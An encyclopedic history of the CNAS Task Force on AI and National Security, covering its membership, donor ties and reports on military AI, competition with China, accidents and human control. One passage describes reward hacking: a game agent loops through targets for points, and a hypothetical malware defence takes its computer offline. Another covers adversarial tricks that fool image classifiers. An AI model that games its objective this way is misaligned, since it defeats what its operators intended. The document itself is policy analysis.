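# The CNAS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)

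## How the task force was set up and who sat on it

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security was a group of former officials, company executives and academics who advised the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect US security. It ran from March 2018 until 2023. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, co-chaired it, first with the computer scientist Andrew Moore and later with Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

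Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS describes itself as bipartisan and takes no institutional positions, and many of its staff and board members have held senior government posts. It is fairly small, with 45 to 50 full-time employees and an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Work was its chief executive in 2013 and 2014, before he went to the Pentagon. Flournoy, who also joined the task force, held the job from 2014 to 2017.

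### Why 2018

The task force belonged to a larger research program, the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative. The program began in July 2017 under Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons (Urwitz 2017, *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*). It studied how AI might change the way wars start and are fought, and which countries would gain power from AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* also includes questions about cooperation, such as how governments might react to an AI accident and whether openness among researchers makes cooperation easier.

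Part of the background to the task force was Project Maven, which Work created by memorandum on April 26, 2017, while still in office. In the memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), he wrote that "we need to do much more, and move much faster" on AI. Analysts had far more drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State than they could watch, and Maven's first task was to field software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert them. The team was to work in 90-day cycles and report to Work every month. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) noted that the project started with 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense, and was waiting for $70 million from Congress.

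China had meanwhile adopted a national AI plan, which CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* dates to July 20, 2017, and had vowed to lead the world in the field by 2030. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University.)

The Pentagon's difficulty was that the best AI work was going on in companies that did not depend on it for business. Maven's director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had already sought partners. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* describes an October 2017 event where he addressed more than 300 people from industry and academia. On the day the task force started, Metz (2018) wrote in the New York Times article *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I* that the open question was whether employees of the big technology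 companies would cooperate.

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Maven, and in June 2018 Google told staff that it would stop work on the project when its contract expired in March 2019, according to a Washington Post report that CNAS (2018) reposted. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (Wagner, 2018) quoted Work as calling relations between Google and the department "quite fraught." The task force spent its first months trying to bring the two sides together as their relations worsened.

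### The launch and the agenda

CNAS launched the task force on March 15, 2018, with a press briefing by Work, Scharre and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company called SparkCognition. Moore could not attend. CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) has Scharre setting out five areas of work:

- keeping the United States a leader in AI research, through science education and incentives for innovation at home;
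- helping the federal government to adopt AI, which meant better contracting methods and hiring people with the right skills;
- countering malicious uses, for which his examples were Russian bots on Twitter and the Islamic State's homemade explosive drones;
- making sure that the government's own uses were safe and lawful, under the laws of armed conflict for the military and under privacy law at home;
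- national competitiveness, including how the country would get through changes in the job market.

The last item seems to have mattered least. Work listed only the first four in his June 2018 preface to *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the CNAS primer that he said gave the task force its "intellectual vector."

The leaders stressed human control on the fourth item. Work told reporters that the Pentagon was "intent on trying to keep humans in the loop," meaning that a person must approve a machine's action before the machine takes it. In the launch announcement, Moore wanted "ultimate decision authority" to stay with the human. Work also said he did not see the task force's business as an arms race with China. He then called China the "pacing competitor" in AI, compared the contest to the Space Race and suggested the United States might need a national AI agency.

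Husain said China was spending $150 billion a year on AI, compared with about $1.2 billion by the US government. That comparison is poorly supported. The next year, CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) concluded that complete annual figures for Chinese government spending were not publicly available, and it could cite only announcements of multi-year plans.

### How it worked

When a reporter at the briefing asked what the task force would produce, Scharre and Work gave slightly different answers. Scharre said its members would inform a series of CNAS reports due later that year. CNAS had deliberately picked people with different views, he said, and did not want to make everyone sign a list of agreed recommendations. It was still undecided whether the group would write anything of its own. Work, who was more ambitious, hoped it would "ultimately make some recommendations" on how the country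 should marshal its resources. He spoke of an 18-month effort, which would have ended around September 2019.

No joint report appears to have followed. The closest to one is *The American AI Century*, which came out in December 2019, three months after Work's 18 months ended, and consists almost entirely of recommendations. But Work calls it a "CNAS report" in his foreword. When Scharre presented it at an event in January 2020 (transcribed in CNAS 2020), he counted it as the project's sixth report on AI and thanked the task force's members, who had "helped contribute to this report and our other work on AI."

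Scharre's version therefore won. This arrangement makes it harder to trace ideas to particular members. CNAS's announcements name the members but don't describe their meetings or identify who commented on which draft, and a member who disliked a recommendation had no report in which to dissent. It would be a mistake to read any of the reports as the members' agreed view.

### The members

The first list, which CNAS (2018) published with the launch announcement, had 18 names, not counting three research staff. Four of the 18 ran the group: Work and Moore as co-chairs, Scharre as executive director, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz as research director. The second list, which CNAS (2021) published in August 2021, had 34. The table sorts members by their listed employer, excluding the leaders and research staff.

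| Employer | March 2018 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 5 | 11 |
| Defense contractors | 1 | 4 |
| Technology companies | 2 | 4 |
| AI laboratories and policy research groups | 3 | 4 |
| Consultancies | 2 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

Some of these classifications are arguable. For example, the table counts Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, as a consultant. Neither list includes a serving federal official, but the table doesn't show how widespread government experience was in the group.

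The university members of 2018 included the computer scientists Ed Felten of Princeton and Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, along with Missy Cummings of Duke, a specialist in how people work with automated systems. The members from AI organizations were Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and Shivon Zilis of OpenAI and Neuralink. No one on the list came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Facebook, the kind of company whose help the Pentagon most wanted. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, joined within weeks, according to the biography he gave the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) in April.

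In September 2018, Google hired Moore to lead AI at its cloud business. Business Insider pointed out that he was still co-chairing the task force with the man behind Project Maven, and a former Google employee called the hire "a punch in the face" to the people who had signed the petition. It is unclear when Moore stepped down as co-chair, but by August 2021 he was no longer listed and Sewall was co-chair. MeriTalk's *CNAS AI Task Force Announces New Member* reported that she had first joined as an ordinary member, together with executives from the contractors Leidos and Booz Allen.

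The 2021 announcement also named Martijn Rasser, by then director of CNAS's technology program, as executive director in Scharre's place. Nine new members joined, including Miles Brundage, head of policy research at OpenAI; Charina Chou, who worked on emerging technology policy at Google; and Shanahan, who had retired from the Air Force. Shanahan was now on the same task force as the official who had created Maven. After running Maven, he had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI, according to the *Jack Shanahan Bio*.

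Turnover was high for a group of this sort, with only seven of the 14 ordinary members from 2018 still there in 2021. Husain, CNAS's partner at the launch, was among those who had left. The task force had grown since 2018, mostly by adding members from universities, contractors and consulting firms. Few members in either year worked mainly on AI safety or ethics, though by 2021 those who did included Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and the ethicist Patrick Lin.

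CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)* gives the task force's years of operation but no reason for its closure. On November 30, 2023, CNAS (2023) announced an AI Governance Forum under Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. Its remit was wider and included AI regulation in general. Nine of the forum's 24 members had sat on the task force, including Work, Sewall, Scharre and Brundage. The forum also had members from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and the AI company Anthropic. It looks like a successor to the task force, although CNAS did not announce it as one.

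### Money and interests

SparkCognition's position was the oddest. In the launch announcement, CNAS was "joined in this effort" by Husain, who spoke of a partnership between his company and the think tank. The announcement did not say whether the partnership involved money. Husain used part of the press briefing to describe SparkCognition's business, including an AI project for the Air Force and other defense work that he could not discuss, and he argued that the Pentagon should make it easier for young companies to sell to it. Many people without a stake in procurement have made the same reasonable argument, but Husain was making it as a vendor, at the launch of a body that would advise on government adoption of AI. The link had grown closer by February 2022. SparkCognition Government Systems' *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022) shows that Work, who had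 been co-chair of the task force the previous August, was by then on the board of the company's government business.

Other members' employers gave CNAS money directly. *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on the conservative Capital Research Center's site InfluenceWatch, reproduces CNAS's donor list for fiscal 2020. Cisco, DataRobot, Google, Leidos and Lockheed Martin each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Booz Allen and Deloitte each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together the seven companies gave between $600,000 and $1.45 million, roughly 5 to 13 percent of CNAS's $11 million revenue that year, though not necessarily for work on AI. They employed eight of the task force's 31 ordinary members in August 2021. A large gift evidently did not guarantee a seat, since Northrop Grumman, the biggest donor among the contractors at $500,000 or more, had nobody on either membership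 list.

The sharpest criticism of CNAS over such money came from the Revolving Door Project (2021), in *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"*. The group, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, judged CNAS by a standard it attributed to CNAS's own leaders, that defense money is acceptable for general work on defense but creates a conflict once a report discusses a donor's particular product. It said that in 2018 CNAS had recommended that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers without disclosing in the report that the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was a major donor. It also said that the United Arab Emirates had paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on drone exports, and that CNAS later published some of the findings, including a call to loosen those rules, without mentioning the payment.

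Neither case involved the task force, though drone exports came up at its launch, where Husain suggested that spreading such systems among allies might be a good thing. A co-author of the critical report also wrote about it in Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). The article cites a Center for International Policy review of 50 large think tanks, in which CNAS had received the most money from defense contractors between 2014 and 2019. It concedes that companies may simply give to people who already agree with them, but argues that outsiders cannot tell whether this is so without proper disclosure.

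CNAS replied that it "rigorously adheres to" its policy on intellectual independence, which it publishes along with its funding rules. Under the policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control and makes this a condition in its letters accepting contributions. It names its donors once a year on its website and "may do so in other contexts as well." The critics mostly objected that this further disclosure was optional. Editorial control protects an author from a donor who wants a sentence changed, but it does little for a reader who comes across a single report and has no reason to look up the annual list. The policy also has no rule for outside advisers, such as the members of the task force, whose employers may sell the kind of technology that a report recommends the government buy.

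## The reports on uses of AI and on competition between states

In June and July 2018, three months after the launch, CNAS published three reports on AI. They formally belonged to the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative rather than the task force, but Scharre and Horowitz, the task force's executive director and research director, co-wrote all three. A fourth report, published in December 2019, set out a plan for Congress and the White House based on the themes of the first three.

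### How AI systems fail

The first report was the primer by Scharre and Horowitz, which CNAS published on June 19, 2018. Its central point was that all existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system was good in only one domain. One example was DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and no version could apply what it had learned to another game.

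Narrowness makes a system brittle. The system works well until conditions differ from those it was built or trained for, then fails suddenly because it cannot take the wider context into account. Missy Cummings, a task force member, gave an example in an essay for a *Policy Roundtable* collection introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. An image classifier recognized a school bus, a scooter and a fire truck in normal positions, but when they were at odd angles, its labels included "punching bag," "parachute" and "bobsled."

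Some of the other failures the primer describes do not depend on machine learning, in which a program works out its behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million when its fairly simple algorithms made 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes. Scharre and Horowitz used the case to show that even the owners of an automated system may be unable to predict what it will do.

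Reward hacking is more specific to learning systems. A designer sets a score for the system to maximize, and the system learns to score well without doing what the designer wanted. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent earned more points by circling through targets that kept reappearing than it could by finishing the race. Scharre and Horowitz imagined a military version, in which a program assigned to keep malware off a computer takes the computer offline.

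A system can also fail if its training data differs from real conditions. This is a particular problem for armed forces because nobody can simulate a war realistically, so they may not discover the mismatch until they are fighting. Automated systems can also fail by reacting to each other, as in 2011, when two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. And an enemy can cause failures on purpose, against which there was no workable defense. Researchers had already made a classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and a few stickers could make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour sign.

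None of the primer's examples of failure was a military system in service. Most came from games, laboratories and markets, so they show how military AI might fail but not how often. The primer's modest policy conclusion did not depend on the failure rate. Scharre and Horowitz expected governments to use AI despite its flaws, just as they use computers that can be hacked, and wanted the United States to spend more on making AI safe.

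### Uses in war and intelligence

CNAS published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, by Horowitz, Scharre, Gregory Allen, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle, on July 10, 2018. The first half gives examples of what AI might do for national security, without ranking them.

The report's first example of a military use was processing drone video, which Project Maven was already doing. It suggested that later systems could combine several sources of intelligence and direct people's attention to what mattered. In electronic warfare, one AI system could try to get a radio signal through while another tried to jam it, and both would improve with practice. Similar contests between neural networks could produce fake images for camouflage and decoys. Programs could also try out tactics in simulated battles and might find moves that surprised human officers.

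The most delicate use was in command, where AI could help commanders absorb information and pass on orders faster. The authors added that systems with delegated authority could react "without waiting for human approval," which is in tension with what Work had told reporters in March about keeping humans in the loop. They acknowledged that faster combat might leave people with less control over war, but they didn't say which decisions a commander could safely delegate. Their case was stronger for accounting, travel and equipment maintenance, where the Pentagon could often buy proven commercial software.

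In intelligence work, AI could find connections across large amounts of data, transcribe and translate foreign recordings, and flag unusual activity that might point to a terrorist or an impending attack. It also threatened intelligence officers, because facial recognition, biometric records and stolen databases would make it harder for them to travel under false names, although AI might also help to fabricate a convincing past. The authors said that AI systems "generally perform poorly at reading comprehension" and would not replace human analysts, but would take over routine tasks and leave the analysts to think about adversaries.

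The report's firmest forecast was about deepfakes, AI forgeries of a person's voice or image. In 2018 these still looked and sounded wrong to most people. The report estimated that they would probably fool untrained people within five years, and perhaps experts within a few years as well. It noted that President Nixon kept enough support in the Senate to stay in office until the release of the Watergate tapes. If anyone could forge such a tape, people might no longer accept a real one as proof.

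Much of the second half is about jobs. The report compares estimates of which tasks machines could take over with the ages of American workers in each industry, and finds the youngest most exposed. It describes this as partly reassuring, since young people have the most time to retrain, but notes that many pay for college with the kind of entry-level work that might disappear.

### Why adoption matters as much as invention

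*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which CNAS published on July 25, 2018, discusses AI and the balance of power. Horowitz, Allen and Scharre wrote it with Elsa Kania, who had written for CNAS about AI in the Chinese military. They started from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. Countries can rarely keep such a technology to themselves. Stealth aircraft gave the United States an advantage for a generation, but stealth was a separate technology with only military uses.

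A country can therefore invent something and still lose the benefit to a rival that makes better use of it. The report's best example is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first one, but the Royal Navy led the world in battleships and wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The United States and Japan saw that a carrier was a floating airfield, and within a generation they had ended the battleship's dominance. Similarly, a country might lead in AI research but fall behind militarily because its forces would not reorganize to use the results.

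The authors said it was too early to know what would make a country powerful in AI. They suggested six elements:

- large amounts of the right data, since phone records are useless for teaching a system to read satellite images;
- skilled people, who were so scarce that new PhDs could often earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year;
- computing power;
- organizations with the staff, strategy and incentives to adopt AI;
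- cooperation between government and companies, in which they thought China had a significant edge;
- willingness to act, because a country may restrict some uses of AI to protect privacy or other values.

Computing power is unusual on this list because running an advanced system can take far less of it than training one. Training requires specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which favors rich countries and large companies. But researchers often put trained models online for free, so a country that could never have built a system might still get to use it. The authors expected this to happen fastest where military and commercial needs overlap, as in image recognition. Battle-management software has few civilian buyers and would be easier to keep secret.

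Three country studies followed, on China, India and Russia. China wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. (This may be the source of the figure Husain gave at the launch for China's annual spending.) The government had assigned fields to a "national team" of companies, including autonomous vehicles to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. The armed forces hoped to use AI to leap ahead of the United States. India had plenty of engineers but too few AI specialists, and its AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. Russia was investing only about $12.5 million a year in AI, mostly through its defense ministry and arms industry, but was openly developing weapons that would use it.

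These studies only partly fit the argument, because they mostly record plans, budgets and statements by officials. Such material is easier to find than evidence of whether an army has changed how it works, which matters more by the studies' own reasoning.

The report closed with recommendations in eleven areas: strategy, research, funding, acquisitions, safety, metrics, education, immigration, data, competition and norms. It gave no cost estimates or deadlines for them. Most were general, such as having a national AI strategy and increasing government spending on research that companies would not pay for. A few were more specific, such as having "red teams" attack AI tools before deployment and setting up a program to track AI progress abroad.

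### The American AI Century

Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen wrote the December 2019 report, which made 25 recommendations, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). A week later, CNAS's *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made a brief case for the report, arguing that leadership in AI would confer more economic, political and military strength than leadership in any other emerging technology.

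The largest proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025, five times the 2020 level. CNAS called this affordable because it was less than 19 percent of the president's fiscal 2020 request for all unclassified research. Most of the new money would go to risky basic science that companies had little reason to fund.

On immigration, the authors wanted Congress to raise the limit on H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and to remove it for people with advanced degrees. The limit had been 85,000 a year since 2005, while applications had reached 236,000 in 2017. They also proposed a new route for foreign graduate students in AI, who would promise to work in the United States for ten years and could then stay permanently.

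The most strategic proposals concerned chips. China depended on foreign chips and wanted to make its own, but it needed foreign equipment to do so. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the equipment market, and one Dutch company was the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the newest chips. The proposals were therefore for the United States and its allies to restrict sales of such equipment to China together, and to keep controls on the chips themselves "rare and targeted." Another proposal was for allies to share the cost of new chip plants, at $10 billion to $20 billion each, partly because Taiwan had over 70 percent of contract chip manufacturing and was a possible site of war.

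The authors conceded that export controls would cost American equipment makers sales that paid for their research, and hoped that public money would make up for the loss. Only one of their seven groups of recommendations addressed the main lesson of the 2018 competition report, which concerned the government's own ability to use AI. The rest dealt mainly with research, talent, chips, protecting technology and setting rules. This is perhaps natural in a plan addressed to Congress, which can fund a laboratory more easily than it can change how an agency works.

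### How the 2018 forecasts have held up

The claim that AI is narrow is out of date. A single language model can now write software, translate, analyze images and answer questions on most subjects. According to WHYY's *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), the US military reportedly used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, in strikes in Iran and Venezuela. In 2018 Scharre and Horowitz treated general systems as hypothetical, though they wrote that machines lacked general reasoning "at least for now" and named progress toward it as one of the main uncertainties. The failures they listed have held up better than their explanation of them, since language models are far less narrow than AlphaZero but still make unexpected mistakes and exploit badly designed goals.

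The report's description of AI as poor at reading comprehension is also out of date. Summarizing long documents, which the report predicted would become possible as systems improved, is now one of the most common uses of AI.

The deepfake forecast was about right. By July 2023, when its five years ended, cloned voices and AI-generated photographs were fooling many people. Convincing live video came slightly later. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes.

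Computing power has mattered at least as much as CNAS expected, and governments now compete over it. The United States barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which went further than the "rare and targeted" controls that CNAS had recommended in 2019. President Trump later allowed exports of one powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 percent fee, and critics said that this compromised national security, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. CNAS has since drawn attention to a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the equipment used to make advanced chips.

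But an advantage in chips has not stopped other countries from developing strong models. In a 2026 discussion, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, the host called recent Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 "very impressive," though the best Chinese models remain some months behind the American ones. Scharre (2026) goes further and argues that the United States will have no lasting advantage in AI or drones, because both are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. He and his co-authors made a similar argument about trained models in 2018.

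The forecast about intelligence analysts is the hardest to judge. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have replaced its analysts with AI, so the forecast has held so far. But it had no date, and the reason behind it has weakened. It was based on the view that AI lacked the common sense to interpret information and could only sort it. Today's models can draft an assessment and argue for it, so the case for a human analyst now depends more on whether anyone should trust the draft.

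### Is it a race?

The 2018 competition report borrowed a comparison with the space race from Work and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, but with reservations. Its authors pointed out that only two countries had been serious competitors in space, while many were competing in AI, and that companies would build most of the key technology anyway. They still thought the country "may very well be in a new space race" and feared that its "Sputnik moment" would come too late. (They dated the first Soviet crewed flight to 1958. It was in 1961.)

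Robert Work readily described the development of AI as a race. In his foreword to *The American AI Century*, he wrote that the United States should respond to AI as it had to the space race, and the report cited the cost of the Apollo program to present spending of $25 billion a year as reasonable. In January 2020, speaking of the national commission on AI, where he was vice chair, he said: "We want America to win the AI technology race," according to the CNAS transcript. Politicians used stronger language. Foreign Policy (2019) quoted the presidential candidate Andrew Yang as saying that the country was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China right now."

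By then Scharre was arguing against talk of a race. In Foreign Affairs (2019) he wrote that the real danger was the perception of a race, which could lead every country to deploy unsafe AI. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), he and Horowitz called worries about an AI arms race "overblown" and said that armed forces' behavior looked more like the routine adoption of a new technology.

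Scharre made the full argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (June 2021), using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Under that definition, two rivals each increase military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Their spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, compared with a historical norm of 4 or 5 percent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre concluded that the competition was better described as a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to become safer make others less safe, provoking a response. He still rejected the idea of a spending race in an October 2025 interview, when AI was barely 1 percent of the defense budget.

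The figures show that AI was not driving up military budgets, but they don't show how fast spending on AI itself was growing. They also leave out private spending, which matters because if AI is a general-purpose technology, as Scharre holds, a country can gain military power from models that private companies have paid for. Scharre argued that private investment counted against calling the competition an arms race because most of it did not go into weapons, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly notes that the leading companies are not building weapons. The reported use of Claude in Iran and Venezuela makes that distinction less reassuring than it was in 2021.

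Scharre also accepted that countries might be in a "technology race" to adopt AI across their economies, so he and Work disagreed less than their language suggests. A rival government probably would not care much about the difference between an arms race and a technology race that America intends to win. Horowitz and colleagues called the term "arms race" potentially inappropriate, but nearly 88 percent of the participants at their colloquium thought an arms race in military AI was at least somewhat likely within 15 years.

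The argument has since moved from defense spending to AI as a whole. In July 2025 the Trump administration released a plan called "Winning the AI Race." *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects that this treats the competition like the space race, with one finish line and one winner, when the United States and China are following different paths. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) covers competition to build artificial general intelligence, which the 2018 primer had treated as hypothetical. It examines whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before anyone succeeds.

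*The American AI Century* mostly used the space race as a precedent for spending public money on research. It is a good precedent for that, but a poor model for the competition that the 2018 report described, in which many countries adopt the same technology at different speeds. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre treated the space race as one of several useful comparisons, along with the industrial revolutions, the nuclear age and the early internet.

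## The reports on accidents, loss of control and unintended war

CNAS also published three reports on how military technology might cause a disaster that nobody intended. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote the first, which came out on May 30, 2018, three weeks before the primer. He was on neither of the published lists of task force members, and his project began before the task force did, with an August 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks. The foundation later recommended another $400,352 for Danzig to present his argument to officials in the United States and abroad. It also helped fund the 2022 report on arms control, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the 2021 report on international stability.

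Scharre hosted the launch of Danzig's report, according to CNAS. But Danzig doubted the safeguard of keeping a human in the loop, which the task force's leaders had stressed in March.

### Danzig's argument

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to want better technology than its opponents, but argued that superiority would not by itself make the country safe.

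Danzig argued that deterrence, the usual reason given for seeking superiority, does nothing to prevent accidents, because it works only on someone who is deciding whether to attack. From experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expected that complex new technologies would sometimes malfunction, behave in ways their designers had not foreseen, or be sabotaged. New technology also tends to spread soon after it is invented, often to countries that spend less on safety. As more systems interact, more can go wrong. Danzig concluded that progress toward superiority would increase the risk of losing control. He thought nobody could estimate that risk reliably, and he saw no way to stop it from growing.

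The premise that technology spreads quickly holds better for AI than for stealth aircraft, as the 2018 competition report's comparison of the two suggests. It is less clear how much of the risk comes from American efforts, because rivals would probably develop many of the same technologies anyway. This objection does little to weaken Danzig's advice, since he did not ask the United States to give up its lead.

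Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* illustrates the argument with historical cases from Danzig and other sources. The United States once accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, which did not detonate. Its scientists also underestimated the yield of a test at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout reached more than 600 people. Danzig's own example of compounding failures was August 1914. The great powers had never used railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization together on such a scale, and each feared that the other side would be ready first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos, so he had no usable alternative even though he was in charge.

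Danzig proposed three kinds of remedy. The first was to plan for failure by shifting some of the military's effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents.

The second was safer design, since it is very expensive to add controls once people depend on a technology. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, was built to shut down after a set date. Danzig also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used before starting a program. Its questions included whether the agency would regret developing the technology if someone leaked or stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program. IFP's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* recommends what appears to be the same set of questions to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

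The third remedy, which Danzig called the most demanding, was to help opponents control their technology through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control had been slow and imperfect but worthwhile. There are nine nuclear powers today, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens.

### Does a human in the loop prevent accidents?

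Danzig wrote that keeping humans in the loop appeared to be "of little and declining benefit," mainly because the person usually depends on the machine for information. A missile crew, for example, sees an incoming missile only on a screen, after a computer has combined and interpreted the data. Breaking Defense described a hypothetical AI system that blames Russia for a cyberattack by North Korea. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering an attack on the wrong country.

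People also trust machines too readily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for a threat and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The Army then ordered Patriot units to turn off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned it back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot.

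Relying on automation can also leave people unable to take over when it fails. On Air France flight 447, a sensor fault made the autopilot switch off, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz and Scharre co-wrote, warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, and of operators losing skills they no longer practice.

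Work and Moore insisted in March 2018 that a person should keep the final authority. Work had raised a difficulty with this in 2016, when he asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad." The primer's account of brittleness offers some support for relying on people, because a person may notice a change in circumstances that a machine misses.

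The best evidence for relying on human judgment comes from nuclear false alarms. In November 1979 someone accidentally fed a test scenario of a Soviet attack into an American warning system. Officers discovered the mistake by checking a separate warning system, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a reported American attack was a false alarm. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) says he based his decision on a guess and gut instinct, and that an officer who simply trusted the system might have started a nuclear war.

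A few famous cases cannot establish how often people catch a machine's errors, but they suggest what helps. The officers in 1979 had a second source of information, and Petrov was willing to doubt his equipment. The Patriot operators had one minute and trusted their equipment. Danzig was right that human approval is a weak check when the person has no time and no independent information, and AI may reduce both. Work and Moore were right that someone must have the authority to refuse. Their rule also makes clear who is responsible for an attack, even if it doesn't prevent a mistake.

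Later writers have mostly taken positions between these two. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported concern among its advisers that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" for nuclear decisions, since AI can make the information people receive less reliable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that military operations will become too complex for meaningful oversight. It suggests that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep human control.

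### How AI could lead to an unintended war

Horowitz and Scharre published *AI and International Stability* with CNAS in January 2021, after workshops in Washington, Oxford, Stanford and online. They worried less than Danzig about technology in general and described more specifically how AI might turn a crisis into a war.

One danger was that combat would become too fast for people to control. Chinese writers had called this a battlefield "singularity" and Americans called it "hyperwar," a term that Horowitz and Scharre traced to a 2017 article by the retired general John Allen and Amir Husain, who had helped to launch the task force. Commanders might feel forced to hand decisions to machines because their opponents were doing so. A minor accident could then grow into a major battle before anyone could intervene. Ending a war could be harder too, since nobody can recall a drone that is out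 of radio contact. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that this problem is older than AI. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

A second danger was rushed testing. If a country thinks its rival is about to field a new AI system, it may shorten its own tests to keep up, and the rival may then do the same. Horowitz and Scharre called this a "race to the bottom" on safety, which can happen even if neither country is spending much on AI. They thought the pressure would be greatest just before and during a war. Their examples included the hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War, Germany's spending on immature jets and ballistic missiles in the Second, and commercial pressure on the makers of self-driving cars and airliners. None of these involved an armed force rushing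 out an AI system, and they noted that militaries have strong reasons to want equipment that works. Their prediction was plausible in 2021, but they had not shown that such a race was happening.

Machines might also fail to understand what a commander wanted. Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A ship's captain can balance both parts of that order as events unfold, and can ignore guidance that no longer makes sense. An autonomous system follows its programming, so its commanders have to decide in advance how it will act in situations they may not have imagined. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That claim is out of date, because language models now routinely interpret vague instructions. The harder question today is whether a commander can predict how a model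 will interpret an order.

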